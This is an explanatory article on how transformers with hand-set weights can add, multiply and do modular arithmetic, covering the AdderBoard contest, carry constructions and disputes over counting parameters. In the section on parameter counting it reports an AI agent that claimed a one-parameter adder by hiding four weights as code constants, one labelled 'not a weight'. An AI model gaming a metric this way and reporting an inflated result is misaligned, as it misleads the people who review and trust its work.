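A more compact table needs only $|S| - 1$ units, a result he leaves as an exercise. One solution is to connect the stored values with straight lines, using a hinge wherever the slope changes. This also explains why the carry formula needs so few units. The digit rises with slope 1 everywhere except between 9 and 10, so once the residual connection supplies that slope, only the hinges at 9 and 10 are needed. A function with no pattern, such as a random code for each sum, would need nearly all the hinges.

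The full adder's attention heads assemble the total, say 123, and its feed-forward layer stores which digit to print for each total and output position. For $n$-digit numbers, there are $2 \cdot 10^n - 1$ totals and $n+1$ output positions, and each combination takes three hidden units.

| Digits per number | Possible totals | Hidden units | Parameters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 19 | 114 | 2,088 |
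| 2 | 199 | 1,791 | 27,432 |
| 3 | 1,999 | 23,988 | 360,576 |

Each added digit multiplies the number of totals by ten and adds an output position, so the number of parameters grows about thirteenfold. At three digits, 99.8% of the parameters are in the feed-forward layer. With 15 parameters per hidden unit, a ten-digit version would need about 10 trillion parameters.

Working column by column avoids this. A column with its incoming carry has only 20 possible sums, however long the numbers are, and the same weights handle every column. A spike table would need only 60 hidden units, and two hinges can replace them. This is why the smallest ten-digit adders in the contest can have so few parameters. Training can also produce a column-wise split. The trained adder in *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* uses its feed-forward layer to detect sums of ten or more, and the one in *Understanding Addition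 in Transformers* handles the digits in separate parallel streams.

### Passing the carry to the next column

Unlike the lookup table, column-by-column addition has to keep the carry from one column to the next. In the example above, the network prints the 6 and then needs the 1 for the next column. Papailiopoulos's rules forbid the surrounding program from passing a carry variable between runs. A one-layer network can't fetch the carry from the previous position either, because its only attention layer comes before the feed-forward layer that computed the carry. The next run therefore has only the tokens to work with.

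*Position Coupling* (2024) gives a construction that recovers the carry from them. Let $a$ and $b$ be the two digits of the previous column and $c$ the digit that the network printed for it. Then

$$a + b - c = 10 \cdot \text{carry out} - \text{carry in}$$

One attention head adds up the current column, and a second computes $a + b - c$ for the previous column. The second result is 9 or 10 if the previous column produced a carry, and −1 or 0 if it didn't. Large attention scores keep the error in each total below 0.1.

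Finding the old carry and then computing the new one looks like two nonlinear steps, but one feed-forward layer can be enough. Dividing $a + b - c$ by 10 gives the carry to within 0.1 without any hinge, and the widened hinges tolerate that error. Here is 653 + 049, lowest digit first:

| Column | Column sum | Previous $a+b-c$ | $s$ | Printed digit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Units | 12 | – | 12 | 2 |
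| Tens | 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 6 | 9 | 6.9 | 7 |
| Thousands | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The output is 0702 when read backwards. In the hundreds row, the previous column summed to only 9, so the 0 printed there shows that the column received a carry and produced another.

Handled this way, carries add no depth. One layer is enough for any number of columns with distinct position codes, and the network runs once per digit, as a decoder must anyway. In *Position Coupling*, the maximum length grows exponentially with vector size, and vectors with 33 entries are enough for numbers of up to 254 digits.

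The method depends on printing the lowest digit first. If it printed the highest digit first, the first run would have to determine whether a carry reaches the top column. In 9999999999 + 0000000001, that carry starts at the last digits. If each layer moved the carry up by one column, $n$-digit addition would take about $n$ layers.

Hardware designers avoid the same delay with *carry lookahead*. A column *generates* a carry if its digits sum to 10 or more, whatever comes in. It *propagates* one if they sum to exactly 9, because then a carry goes out only if one comes in. With sums of 8 or less, no carry gets through. Every column can work out its own type at the same time, with a hinge step at 10 and a spike at 9. Writing $g_i$ and $p_i$ for the two flags and $c_i$ for the carry into column $i$,

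$$c_{i+1} = g_i \lor (p_i \land c_i)$$

Two neighboring blocks of columns can be merged into one block with its own generate and propagate flags. The merged block generates a carry if the upper block does, or if the upper block propagates a carry and the lower block generates one. It propagates a carry if both blocks do. Merging in pairs doubles the block size at each step, so ten columns take four steps and a hundred take seven.

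Attention can shorten this further, because a head can attend across any number of columns at once. The carry out of a column is decided by the nearest column, at or below it, that doesn't sum to 9. With the input written lowest digit first, a first layer can compute the flags at each digit of the second number. In the second layer, the causal mask hides the higher columns, and the attention score rises with position but drops sharply for columns that sum to 9. The head therefore attends to the deciding column and reads whether it generates a carry. If every column so far sums to 9, the head attends to the plus sign, which represents no carry. A third layer brings each column sum and its incoming carry to the output position and computes the digit. Three layers are therefore enough for numbers of any length, with the answer digits in any order, as long as the attention scores stay far enough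 apart.

Higher numerical precision can also replace depth. A carry enters column $i$ exactly when the parts of the two numbers below that column add up to at least $10^i$. A head with place-value weights can compute this total in one step, and two hinges can test whether it reaches $10^i$. The 33-parameter adder that Papailiopoulos lists works this way in a single layer. For the carry out of the tenth column, the hinges must distinguish 0.9999999999 from 1, so this adder too needs 64-bit arithmetic.

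Liu proposes a simpler version that uses only three columns, with weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. It fails only when a carry passes through two columns that both sum to 9. He puts the accuracy at 99.5%, just above the contest's threshold of 99%. That matches the accuracy per digit, since two consecutive columns both sum to 9 with a probability of 1% and a carry reaches them about half the time. But a ten-digit sum has eight places where this can happen, so about 4% of complete answers would be wrong. A carry that starts in the units column and passes through all nine others occurs only about once in two billion random sums. The contest's 10,000 random pairs would almost certainly fail to expose an adder that goes wrong only in that case, but its edge cases include carry chains of the maximum length.

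## How do these parts add two ten-digit numbers, and how few weights do they need?

Most of the hand-set adders in Papailiopoulos's AdderBoard contest appear to work column by column, starting from the units. The 36-parameter adder instead turns the whole input into one number and prints its digits from left to right. The sum 478 + 256 = 734 can illustrate both methods.

### Printing the highest digit first

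Alex Litzenberger guessed that ten-digit addition would take 100 parameters or fewer, and built a two-layer network that has 36 by his count. In his essay, *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, he writes all numbers with leading zeros. For example, the input could be a start token followed by "0000000478+0000000256=", and the output would be "00000000734".

The first layer uses ALiBi to give each digit its place value, with weights that shrink tenfold at each step from a marker. In 478, the 4 is eight steps after the start token and gets a weight of $10^{-8}$, the 7 gets $10^{-9}$ and the 8 gets $10^{-10}$. In units of $10^{-10}$, these weights are 100, 10 and 1. The layer weights the digits of 256 the same way, so six positions hold 400, 70, 8, 200, 50 and 6, and the others hold zero.

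A head in the second layer averages all positions so far, which amounts to adding those six numbers. The processor's floating-point addition turns the 8 and the 6 into 14, so no part of the network works out a carry. The network can print the highest digit first because the total is already 734 before it prints anything.

The network takes each digit it prints back as input and subtracts that digit's value from the total. Once it has printed the 7, that token contributes −700 and the total drops to 34. The task at every step is therefore to print the leading digit of what is left.

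| Place | Left to print | Left ÷ place | Closest $d + \tfrac12$ | Printed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 734 | 0.734 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 734 | 7.34 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 34 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 or 4.5 | 4 |

(Seven more zeros come before the first row.) The network itself compares averages. Just before it outputs the 7, the context holds 31 tokens, and the softmax denominator adds 1, so the sum is divided by 32. The head returns 734/32 = 22.94. The candidates 6, 7 and 8 correspond to 650/32 = 20.31, 750/32 = 23.44 and 850/32 = 26.56, so 7 is closest.

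The last row is a tie, which the network has to round up. It can do this by adding half a unit to the total, which becomes 734.5, then 34.5, then 4.5. The higher digits stay the same, and the last comparison becomes an exact match with 4.

The subtraction needs an extra factor of ten after the equals sign because the answer has eleven digits and the inputs have ten. The printed 7 is therefore nine steps after the equals sign, where a marker's weight stands for 10. Without the extra factor, the 7 would cancel only 70 of the 700 it has to cancel. Litzenberger gives the equals sign an embedding entry that no other token has, probably to supply this factor.

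The eleven-digit total requires double precision because neighboring 32-bit numbers just above ten billion are 1,024 apart, while neighboring 64-bit numbers are at most about four millionths apart. The markers cause a larger error than 64-bit rounding does. Some of the start token's weight remains after the plus sign, which makes the second number too large by one part in $10^{11}$. This error is at most a tenth of a unit, so the half-unit offset can absorb it.

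Litzenberger wrote almost all of the implementation himself. He used Claude Code for some of the debugging, and remembers that it mostly tried to "correct" things he had done on purpose.

### Printing the lowest digit first

A column-wise adder can recover the previous column's carry from its two digits, $a$ and $b$, and the digit printed for it, here called $s$. The formula is ordinary column addition, $a + b + \text{carry in} = s + 10 \cdot \text{carry out}$, rearranged: $a + b - s$ is 0 or −1 without a carry out, and 10 or 9 with one. All four values come up in 478 + 256:

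| Column | Digits | Previous $a+b-s$ | Carry in | Total | Printed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Units | 8 + 6 | – | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 | 14 − 4 = 10 | 1 | 13 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 4 + 2 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Thousands | 0 + 0 | 6 − 7 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 0 + 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Not every column-wise adder needs this: the 33-parameter one adds up the lower columns again in every run.

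Arch222, in *Handwritten Strict Transformer Adder (<100 params)*, relies on the digits already printed. Attention fetches the input digits of the current and previous columns, and the feed-forward layer uses thresholds to find the carry. The input for the example is 0, then 8740000000, then two zeros, then 6520000000, then 0. The units digits are 22 and 10 steps back from the last of these tokens, and the current column's digits stay at those distances as the output grows. The previous column's digits are one step further back, at 23 and 11. The network has four heads, which fits one head for each of these four input digits. The printed digit needs no head because it is the current token.

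On the first run, the "previous column" consists of the zeros just before the units digits, and the current token is also a zero, so the difference is 0 and there is no carry. On the eleventh run, the heads attend to the zeros after the highest digits, so the network outputs only the final carry.

Arch222 also mentions a large constant entry in every token vector. It keeps RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, from distorting the digits. If the constant is 1,000, the divisors for a vector with a 2 and a vector with a 7 differ by only about 2 parts in 100,000, so the digits keep nearly the same proportions. This is much simpler than Leviathan's padding, but it only works if the constant is much larger than every other entry.

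The entries with 50 and 66 parameters have two heads and two query angles, which suits one head for the current column and another for the previous one. But the four smallest entries that Papailiopoulos lists have a single head. One head could serve both columns by giving the current digits ten times the attention weight of the previous ones. Rescaling its output and subtracting a tenth of the printed digit $s$ would give the column sum plus $(a+b-s)/10$, which is within 0.1 of the true total. To get these attention weights, a builder can aim the query almost halfway between the two columns on the circle, slightly nearer to the current one.

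### The contest and its record

AdderBoard grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could for ten-digit addition. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. People then began submitting smaller models, some trained and some hand-coded.

An entry must have at least one self-attention layer and must print its answer one token at a time. The forward pass must be an ordinary computation from tokens to scores, with no string handling or loops over digits, and the program around it must be a decoding loop that would run any transformer. Builders can choose any fixed input format that doesn't contain the answer, including one that reverses the digits or adds filler tokens.

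Nearly all the hand-coded entries score 100% on the test of 10,000 random pairs and 10 edge cases, above the required 99%. An entry that makes no errors on the 10,000 random pairs has a true error rate below about 0.03% on such pairs, at 95% confidence. But random pairs almost never contain small numbers. The chance that both numbers have at most three digits, as in 478 + 256, is one in $10^{14}$.

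A builder can prove that a column-wise adder is correct for all $10^{20}$ inputs instead of testing only a sample. Leaving aside stray attention, each output digit depends only on the current pair of digits, the previous pair, and whether the previous column received a carry. A computer can check all 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 cases. A separate bound on the stray attention completes the proof.

By April 2026, the list had 21 hand-coded entries, ranging from 197 parameters down to 10. Sixteen have one layer. The 10-parameter entry, by the user lokimorty, is a cut-down version of the Qwen language-model architecture with two entries per vector, one head and two hidden units. A dense network of that shape would have 48 weights even without normalization: 20 for the ten digit vectors, 16 for attention and 12 for the gated feed-forward layer. Lokimorty's earlier version had 12 parameters, and the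 notes on the 10-parameter one mention tying the gate through an algebraic identity and merging the constants for the carry. The smallest *trained* entry at that time had 62 parameters.

### Five parameters from an AI agent

*Infinity Machine* describes a research system in which AI agents work on a problem in a sandbox for up to an hour at a time. On October 19, 2026, one of its agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, was given only the contest rules and designed a five-parameter adder, setting the weights itself instead of training them. The work took eight minutes and cost $1.05.

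The input is the digits of the first number from the units up, a zero, the second number in the same order, and another zero. Each number takes up 11 positions with its zero, so the period-11 position code lines up matching digits, and later also the digit printed for that column. The five parameters are:

| Parameter | Value | Role |
|---|---:|---|
| $\omega$ | $2\pi/10$ | turns a digit into an angle, in both input and output |
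| $\lambda$ | 60 | sharpness of attention |
| $g$ | 2 | turns the average of two digits into their sum |
| $\beta$ | $1.5\,\omega$ | threshold for a carry |
| $\kappa$ | 30 | sharpness of the carry decision |

Head A attends to the column after the current token's and averages the two digits to be added next. Head B attends to the current token's own column, which holds the previous pair of digits, $a$ and $b$, and the digit just printed, $s$. The paper gives head B's result as $(a+b-s)/3$. A plain average would be $(a+b+s)/3$, so the sign of $s$ has to change at some point. Since $s$ is also the current token, subtracting two thirds of it from the average would be enough. The result is 0 or −1/3 without a carry, and 10/3 or 3 with one. A sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1, is centered at 1.5 and turns this result into a carry of almost exactly 0 or 1.

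The score for each digit $k$ is then

$$\cos\bigl(gA + \omega \cdot \text{carry} - \omega k\bigr)$$

where $A$ is head A's average, as an angle. In the tens column of the example, the digits and the carry make 7 + 5 + 1 = 13. At 36° per unit, that is 468°, which is the same direction as 108°, the angle of the digit 3. So 3 gets a score of 1, its neighbors 2 and 4 get 0.81, and the network prints 3. The circle drops the ten by itself, and the design needs no hinges to do it.

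This adder tolerates much more error than Litzenberger's. If $\lambda$ multiplies the cosine directly, a neighboring column's attention score is 9.5 below the correct column's, and attention to all the wrong columns together shifts the column sum by less than 0.005. The readout tolerates an error of almost 0.5. The network also never handles a number larger than 19, so it doesn't need double precision.

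The adder solved all 10,010 test problems on each of three random seeds, and its accuracy fell to zero when the agent replaced its weights with random numbers. The agent's operator submitted the adder to AdderBoard as a pull request. A second agent, working in parallel, independently found a six-parameter design that uses a ReLU to drop the ten. *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, November 2026) moves on from tiny adders to agents that write a calculator and other modules into an existing language model.

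### What counts as a parameter?

*Infinity Machine* gives the previous record as "6 (disputed), 10 strict". Disputes of this kind are hard to avoid, because the same network can have very different counts. Litzenberger goes through several for his own design:

| What is free | Count |
|---|---:|
| Only zeros | 95 |
| Also weights that just copy a value | 36 |
| Also the list of candidate digits, reused from the input vectors | 28 |
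| Also fixed rotary patterns in place of some attention weights | about 22 |
| Also all token vectors | about 12 |

(The last three are estimates for variants of the network.) His published code, *TinyAdder*, also has a nine-parameter version. That count includes each distinct number only once, however often it appears in the matrices, and the sequence 0, 1, 2, … comes from a library function. He admits that this stretches the rules. He also says that the ALiBi slope, which makes the network decimal, should arguably be counted.

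AdderBoard counts tied weights once, so reusing the same few numbers in many places lowers the count. A table that gives each of the ten digits a two-entry vector has 20 entries, but a formula such as $d \mapsto (c - \alpha d^2, \beta d)$ generates all of them from three constants. The same table can then serve as the nearest-digit readout at the output. Ordinary language models also often share weights between their input and output tables, and this is accepted practice. The formula is unusual, though, because it puts the order of the digits into the code.

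Fixed position codes don't count as parameters, a convention that goes back to the original transformer. The five-parameter adder relies heavily on such a code. A table of it for 32 positions would hold 64 numbers, and its period, set to 11, lets the network find the matching digits. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* sets stricter rules for a rival contest, counting every parameter, trained or frozen, and every stored table of numbers unless it holds only true-or-false values. Stored position codes therefore count, but sines that the program computes as it runs apparently don't, because they are neither parameters nor stored tables.

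The largest loophole is writing numbers into the code. In the next session of *Infinity Machine*, an agent reported a one-parameter adder after two and a half minutes. It had moved four of the five weights from the parameter list into the forward pass as Python constants, labelling one "not a weight" in a comment. The network's computation was unchanged. When asked what a reviewer might object to, the agent named the constants, and a stricter counter brought the total back to five.

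This case is clear because the constants had been weights a few minutes earlier. It is harder to judge whether a constant that was in the code from the start should count as a weight. All transformers have such constants, including the $\sqrt d$ that divides the attention scores. Replacing the parameters with random numbers doesn't answer the question, because the one-parameter adder would fail that test too, as a real one should.

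Papailiopoulos suggests a different test for the decoding loop, which is whether the same code could do another task with other weights. The smallest adders do badly if this test is applied to the forward pass. With $\omega = 2\pi/8$ and the tokens 8 and 9 removed, the five-parameter network adds in base 8, but no choice of its five numbers is likely to make it sort a list or copy a word. Most of its algorithm is in the architecture, whereas most of a large language model's is in the weights, since the same code can run very different models.

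The parameter count is also a poor measure of how hard the task is. ks2048 (2026) shared the contest on Hacker News in *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers*, and a reader asked whether these networks get gradually worse on 11-digit numbers or fail outright. The five-parameter adder would fail outright, because with one more digit per number, its first output would combine the hundreds digit of one number with the tens digit of the other. (Nine-digit numbers still work because they get another leading zero.) Changing the period from 11 to 12 fixes the 11-digit case, and the period isn't a parameter. For hundred-digit numbers, $\lambda$ would have to increase to about 5,000, but the adder would still have five parameters.

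Parameters also differ in how precise they must be. The five-parameter adder would give the same answers with $\lambda$ at 50 or 100, but Litzenberger's slope has to match $\ln 10$ to about eleven digits. If code doesn't count toward the total, a builder could pack several weights into the digits of one long number and unpack them in the forward pass. A fairer measure would add the length of the code to the number of bits in the weights, but neither contest does this.

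A record of five or ten parameters is therefore an upper bound. It shows that this many adjustable numbers are enough for a particular architecture under one set of counting rules, but none of these entries comes with a proof that fewer would be too few. Comparisons mean most between networks that share an architecture and a way of counting, such as lokimorty's 12- and 10-parameter networks. Counts can differ even between the repository and the leaderboard. Arch222 counts 22 parameters for the four-head adder, while Papailiopoulos lists an entry by the same author, with the same dimensions, at 31.

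## How can hand-set weights multiply?

Each column of a sum contains two digits and a carry of at most 1, but the number of terms in a product's columns varies. Multiplying 12 by 34 on paper involves multiplying every pair of digits, one from each number, and writing each result in the column determined by the two digits' positions. The units column gets 2 × 4 = 8, the tens column gets 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 4 = 4, and the hundreds column gets 1 × 3 = 3. The column totals are 8, 10 and 3. The tens column keeps a 0 and carries a 1 to the hundreds column, so the answer is 408.

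If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the digits, counted from the units up, the total of column $k$ is

$$c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j$$

Two five-digit numbers have 25 such products. The middle column adds five of them and depends on all ten digits. In 99999 × 99999, its products add up to 405, and an incoming carry of 35 brings the total to 440, so it passes on a carry of 44.

A column like this can also count the ones in a number. The product of 10100 and 10101 is 102020100, and its middle digit, 2, is the number of ones in 10100. With more zeros between the digits, the same method counts any number of ones. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) use it to prove that fixed-depth networks that store each number in only a few bits must be impractically wide to multiply long numbers.

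### Adding up the columns

A network that prints the lowest digit first can recover the large carries from its own output, as the column-wise adders do. If a column has total $c$ and printed digit $d$, then $(c-d)/10$ is the outgoing carry minus a tenth of the incoming one. When adding two numbers, that tenth is at most 0.1, too small to affect the hinges' result. When multiplying five-digit factors, it can be 4.4. Adding the previous column's $c-d$, with a weight of 1/100, cuts the error to at most 0.44. The error always has the same sign, so shifting the hinges slightly can correct for it. The carry needs two hinges for every multiple of ten, which makes 88 for totals up to 449.

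Printing the digits in any other order requires carry lookahead, which only works if every carry is 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues meet this condition by grouping columns. If a hundred numbers are added, each contributes at most 99 to a pair of neighboring columns, so the pair's total is at most 9,900. A remainder of at most 99 stays in the pair, and a carry of at most 99 moves to the next pair. Every pair then holds at most 198, so the remaining carries are 0 or 1. Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer of constant depth and width can add any number of numbers this way if its precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

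### Products from a feed-forward layer

A ReLU network cannot multiply all real numbers exactly, because its output is made of flat pieces and a product is curved. When $a = b$, for example, the product is $a^2$, which curves everywhere, and a finite number of ReLU units can bend only at finitely many points. But there are only 100 possible pairs of digits, so a table can store their products.

The obvious table has one hidden unit per pair. If the stream holds one-hot codes for both digits, the unit for the pair $(i,j)$ adds the two matching entries and subtracts 1, so it is active for that pair alone. Nine units can do the same job if $a$ is stored as a number and only $b$ as a one-hot code:

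$$ab = \sum_{j=1}^{9} \max\bigl(0,\; j\,a - 81\,(1 - [b=j])\bigr)$$

where $[b=j]$ is 1 if $b$ equals $j$ and 0 otherwise. For 2 × 4, the unit for $j = 4$ gives 8. The others have 81 subtracted from at most 18, so they stay at zero.

Tables get large when tokens hold more than one digit. Feng and colleagues point out that modern language models usually split numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so 44505 becomes 44 and 505. This amounts to working in base 1000, where a table has to cover a million pairs and even the shortcut takes 999 units.

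An old identity avoids the table by reducing a product to two squares:

$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4}$$

For 2 and 4, this is (36 − 4)/4 = 8. Squaring involves only one number, so it is easier to approximate with hinges. The usual method starts from a tent function, $g(x) = 2\max(0,x) - 4\max(0,x-\tfrac12)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying it $s$ times in a row gives a sawtooth $g_s$ with $2^{s-1}$ teeth, and

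$$x^2 \approx x - \frac{g_1(x)}{4} - \frac{g_2(x)}{16} - \dots - \frac{g_m(x)}{4^m}$$

with an error of at most $4^{-(m+1)}$. For $x = 0.3$, the first three approximations are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.094, and the true square is 0.09.

Each sawtooth needs the previous one as input, so each fourfold gain in accuracy requires another layer. *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds* (Shen, Havrilla and colleagues, 2026) puts the depth of Dmitry Yarotsky's 2017 construction at the order of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for an error of $\varepsilon$. Multiplying two five-digit numbers to within one half takes 17 sawteeth. A transformer's feed-forward layer has only one hidden layer, so this requires 17 transformer layers, or a single layer with about 131,000 hinges for each square.

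Smooth activation functions make this much cheaper because they are already curved. GELU, the activation in GPT-2, is $z$ times the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Near zero, $\mathrm{GELU}(z) + \mathrm{GELU}(-z)$ is almost exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,z^2$. Four hidden units therefore give

$$ab \approx \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{8\,\delta^2}\Bigl[\mathrm{GELU}(\delta(a+b)) + \mathrm{GELU}(-\delta(a+b)) - \mathrm{GELU}(\delta(a-b)) - \mathrm{GELU}(-\delta(a-b))\Bigr]$$

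for a small constant $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.01$, 9 × 9 comes out as 80.56, and with $\delta = 0.001$ as 80.996. Feng and colleagues take from a 2023 paper the general result that four such units can approximate the product of any two bounded numbers to any accuracy. The weights have to grow as the allowed error shrinks, and there is a practical limit: the last step divides by $\delta^2$, which magnifies rounding errors along with everything else.

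Many current language models have gated feed-forward layers, which need no such approximation. A gated unit multiplies one linear function of its input by another that has passed through an activation function. If that activation is ReLU, a single unit multiplies any two nonnegative numbers exactly.

### Products from attention

Attention computes two products, and either can be used to multiply two numbers. The score is a query times a key, and the output is an attention weight times a value.

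Shen and colleagues use the attention score to multiply. They build exact arithmetic as a tool for proving how well transformers approximate functions of noisy data. Each number has its own token, whose vector has five entries: the number, an empty entry, two entries for the position, and a constant 1. The attention applies ReLU to each score and adds up the results, instead of using the usual softmax. The position entries let the builder give every unwanted pair of tokens a negative score, which ReLU turns into zero.

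Multiplying 12 by 34 then takes three transformer blocks. A constant $M$, here 1,000, has to be larger than any number that comes up.

1. The first block copies the 12 into an empty token.
2. In the second block, a head at that token forms the query (12, 1) and finds the key (34, 1000) at the other number's token. The score is 12 × 34 + 1000 = 1408. Adding $M$ keeps negative products from being cut off by the ReLU, and the feed-forward layer removes it again. The token still held a 12, so it now holds 420.
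3. The third block subtracts the 12, which leaves 408.

The result is exact. With one head per product, the same three blocks can multiply many pairs in parallel. Repeating the procedure gives the $r$-th power in a number of blocks proportional to $\ln r$. A reciprocal follows from the geometric series $1/x = c\,(1 + (1-cx) + (1-cx)^2 + \dots)$, which converges for any $c$ that keeps $1 - cx$ between −1 and 1.

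Shen and colleagues present constant depth as an advantage over feed-forward networks, whose depth grows with the required accuracy. It is an advantage, but attention has multiplication built in and a ReLU network doesn't, so the theorem mostly shows how to isolate that operation. The theorem also assumes away much of the difficulty of long multiplication by representing each factor and the product as one real number in one entry, with a known bound and no rounding. Place-value weights can easily turn the tokens "1" and "2" into the number 12, but the theorem doesn't cover turning a product such as 408 back into digits.

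### Five digits with attention alone

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a multiplier for Mehta and colleagues that does the whole calculation, from the digits of the two factors to the digits of their product. Given "12345\*67890=", it prints "0838102050", most significant digit first. It has two attention layers, seven entries per vector, and no feed-forward layers or normalization.

This network uses the other product, weight times value. At each digit $b$ of the second number, a head in the first layer looks back at the digits of the first number and gives each one the score

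$$\ln(b \times \text{place value}) = \ln b + \ln(\text{place value})$$

The query can supply $\ln b$ and the key the logarithm of the place value, so that the attention score is their sum. Softmax exponentiates the score, which turns the sum into the product of $b$ and the place value. The multiplication sign acts as an attention sink. Its exponential, about $10^{17}$, is so much larger than the others that the softmax denominator is nearly constant, so for the other tokens softmax behaves like a plain exponential up to a constant factor.

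In 12 × 34, the head at the 3 gives the digits 1 and 2 exponentials of 30 and 3. If the sink's exponential is $S$, the head returns

$$\frac{30 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 2}{S + 33} \approx \frac{36}{S}$$

and multiplying by $S$ gives 36, which is 3 × 12. At the 4, the same head gives 48. Zero has no logarithm, so a 0 attends only to the sink and gets a partial product of 0. Working digit by digit keeps the logarithms simple, since there are only nine to store. Multiplying by 34 in one step would need the logarithm of 34, and no part of the network computes logarithms of new numbers.

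In the second layer, a head averages the partial products with weights proportional to their place values. In the example, the average is (10 × 36 + 1 × 48)/11 = 408/11. Multiplying by 11 gives the product, 408. In the five-digit network, the factor is 11,111. The network has no separate steps for column totals or carries; the processor's floating-point arithmetic handles them, as in Litzenberger's adder.

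The network reads the digits out by long division. A second head adds up the digits printed so far, each times its place value, and the network subtracts this sum from the product. It uses a sink too, with a larger exponential of about $10^{22}$, as befits place values of up to a billion. Finally the network adds one half. Call the result $X$ and the current place value $p$. The score for digit $k$ is

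$$kX - p\,\frac{k(k+1)}{2}$$

Going from $k-1$ to $k$ changes the score by $X - pk$, so the score rises as long as $k$ times $p$ still fits into $X$. The highest score belongs to the number of whole times that $p$ goes into $X$. (This is the nearest-digit readout, shifted by half a unit so that it rounds down.)

| Place $p$ | Value of printed digits | $X$ | $X/p$ | Printed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
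| 1,000 | 0 | 408.5 | 0.4085 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 408.5 | 4.085 | 4 |
| 10 | 400 | 8.5 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 400 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8 |

Rounding down is not a linear operation, and the network has no feed-forward layer to do it. The scores are linear in $X$ and $p$, and greedy decoding does the rounding by choosing the digit with the highest score. The decoding has to be greedy because the scores are close together. In the last row, the 8 scores 32 and the 7 and 9 both score 31.5, so sampling from the softmax of these scores would print the right digit only about 42% of the time.

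The added half protects the last digit, where $X/p$ would otherwise be a whole number and even a tiny error could push it below. In the first layer, the exponentials other than the sink's add up to at most 99,999, so the result is too small by at most one part in $10^{12}$. For a product near ten billion, that is an error of 0.01. The design should therefore be correct for all ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers. This error bound is a stronger reason to trust the design than its perfect score on 2,000 hidden test problems, which Mehta and colleagues say does not guarantee correct answers on every input.

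This construction doesn't work in single precision. Near 838,102,050, the product in the example above, 32-bit numbers are 64 apart, so the product would be stored as 838,102,080 and its tens digit would be wrong before the readout began. The logarithms cause larger errors. The scores for the digits go up to about 11.4, where neighboring 32-bit numbers are about a millionth apart. A rounding error of half that size, once exponentiated, can shift a product near ten billion by almost 5,000. In 64-bit arithmetic, the corresponding shift is a few hundred-thousandths at most.

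An error in one digit of the readout can also affect the later ones, because each digit depends on a remainder computed partly from the digits before it. If the network prints a 3 instead of the 4 in 408, the remainder is 108.5, and 10 goes into that ten times. No single digit can represent ten, so the network prints a 9, then another 9, and the answer is 0399. If it prints a 5 instead, the remainder is negative, only zeros follow, and the answer is 0500. The network can't change a digit it has already printed, so in both cases the remaining digits bring the answer as close to 408 as they can.

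### Width or precision

These designs differ in what they take as input as well as in size:

| Design | Depth | Width | Precision | Numbers handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares from ReLU units | 17 layers for five digits | constant | the whole product in one entry | longer numbers need more layers |
| Squares from GELU units | 1 layer | 4 hidden units | limited by rounding | best for single digits or short tokens |
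| ReLU attention (Shen and colleagues) | 3 blocks | 5 entries, one head per product | exact real numbers | any size up to a fixed bound, but not as digits |
| Claude's multiplier (Mehta and colleagues) | 2 attention layers | 7 entries | 64-bit | five digits |
| Digits in, digits out (Feng and colleagues) | constant | grows with $n^2$ | grows with $\log n$ | $n$ digits, for any chosen $n$ |

The last row is a theorem that for every length $n$, there is a constant-depth transformer that multiplies two $n$-digit numbers, with width proportional to $n^2$ and precision proportional to $\log n$ bits. One would expect this width if the transformer computes all $n^2$ digit products in parallel. The low precision is also plausible, because a column total is at most $81n$ and so has only about $\log n$ digits.

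Claude's multiplier, by contrast, is tiny because it packs the whole product into one number, which gets two digits longer whenever the factors get one digit longer. Double precision represents every whole number only up to about $9 \times 10^{15}$, so the same design could handle seven-digit factors at most. For hundred-digit factors, it would need more than 660 bits per number. A multiplier that worked column by column would keep every total for those factors to at most 9,000, which fits into 14 bits, but it would have to compute 10,000 digit products.

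## How can angles be used for modular arithmetic?

Modular addition doesn't need the carries that take up much of the work in a digit-based adder, because it keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $p$, the *modulus*. For example, 5 + 4 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2 modulo 7. The possible remainders, from 0 to $p-1$, are called *residues*, and in this section each residue is a single token. The five-parameter adder used a circle to drop the ten from a column sum, and a circle with $p$ positions can do all of modular addition.

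### A clock with seven hours

Put residue $a$ at the angle $2\pi k a/p$, where the whole number $k$ is the *frequency*. With $p = 7$ and $k = 1$, neighboring residues are 51.4° apart. Each token's vector stores the cosine and sine of its angle. Adding two residues then means adding their angles, and since a full turn changes nothing, the circle takes the remainder by itself. If $x$ and $y$ are the angles of $a$ and $b$, the coordinates of the sum are

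$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y, \qquad \sin(x+y) = \sin x\cos y + \cos x\sin y$$

Let $z$ be the angle of a candidate answer $c$. Its score is

$$\cos(x+y)\cos z + \sin(x+y)\sin z = \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The output matrix can compute each token's score, because $\cos z$ and $\sin z$ are constants for that token. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others if $k$ and $p$ have no common factor.

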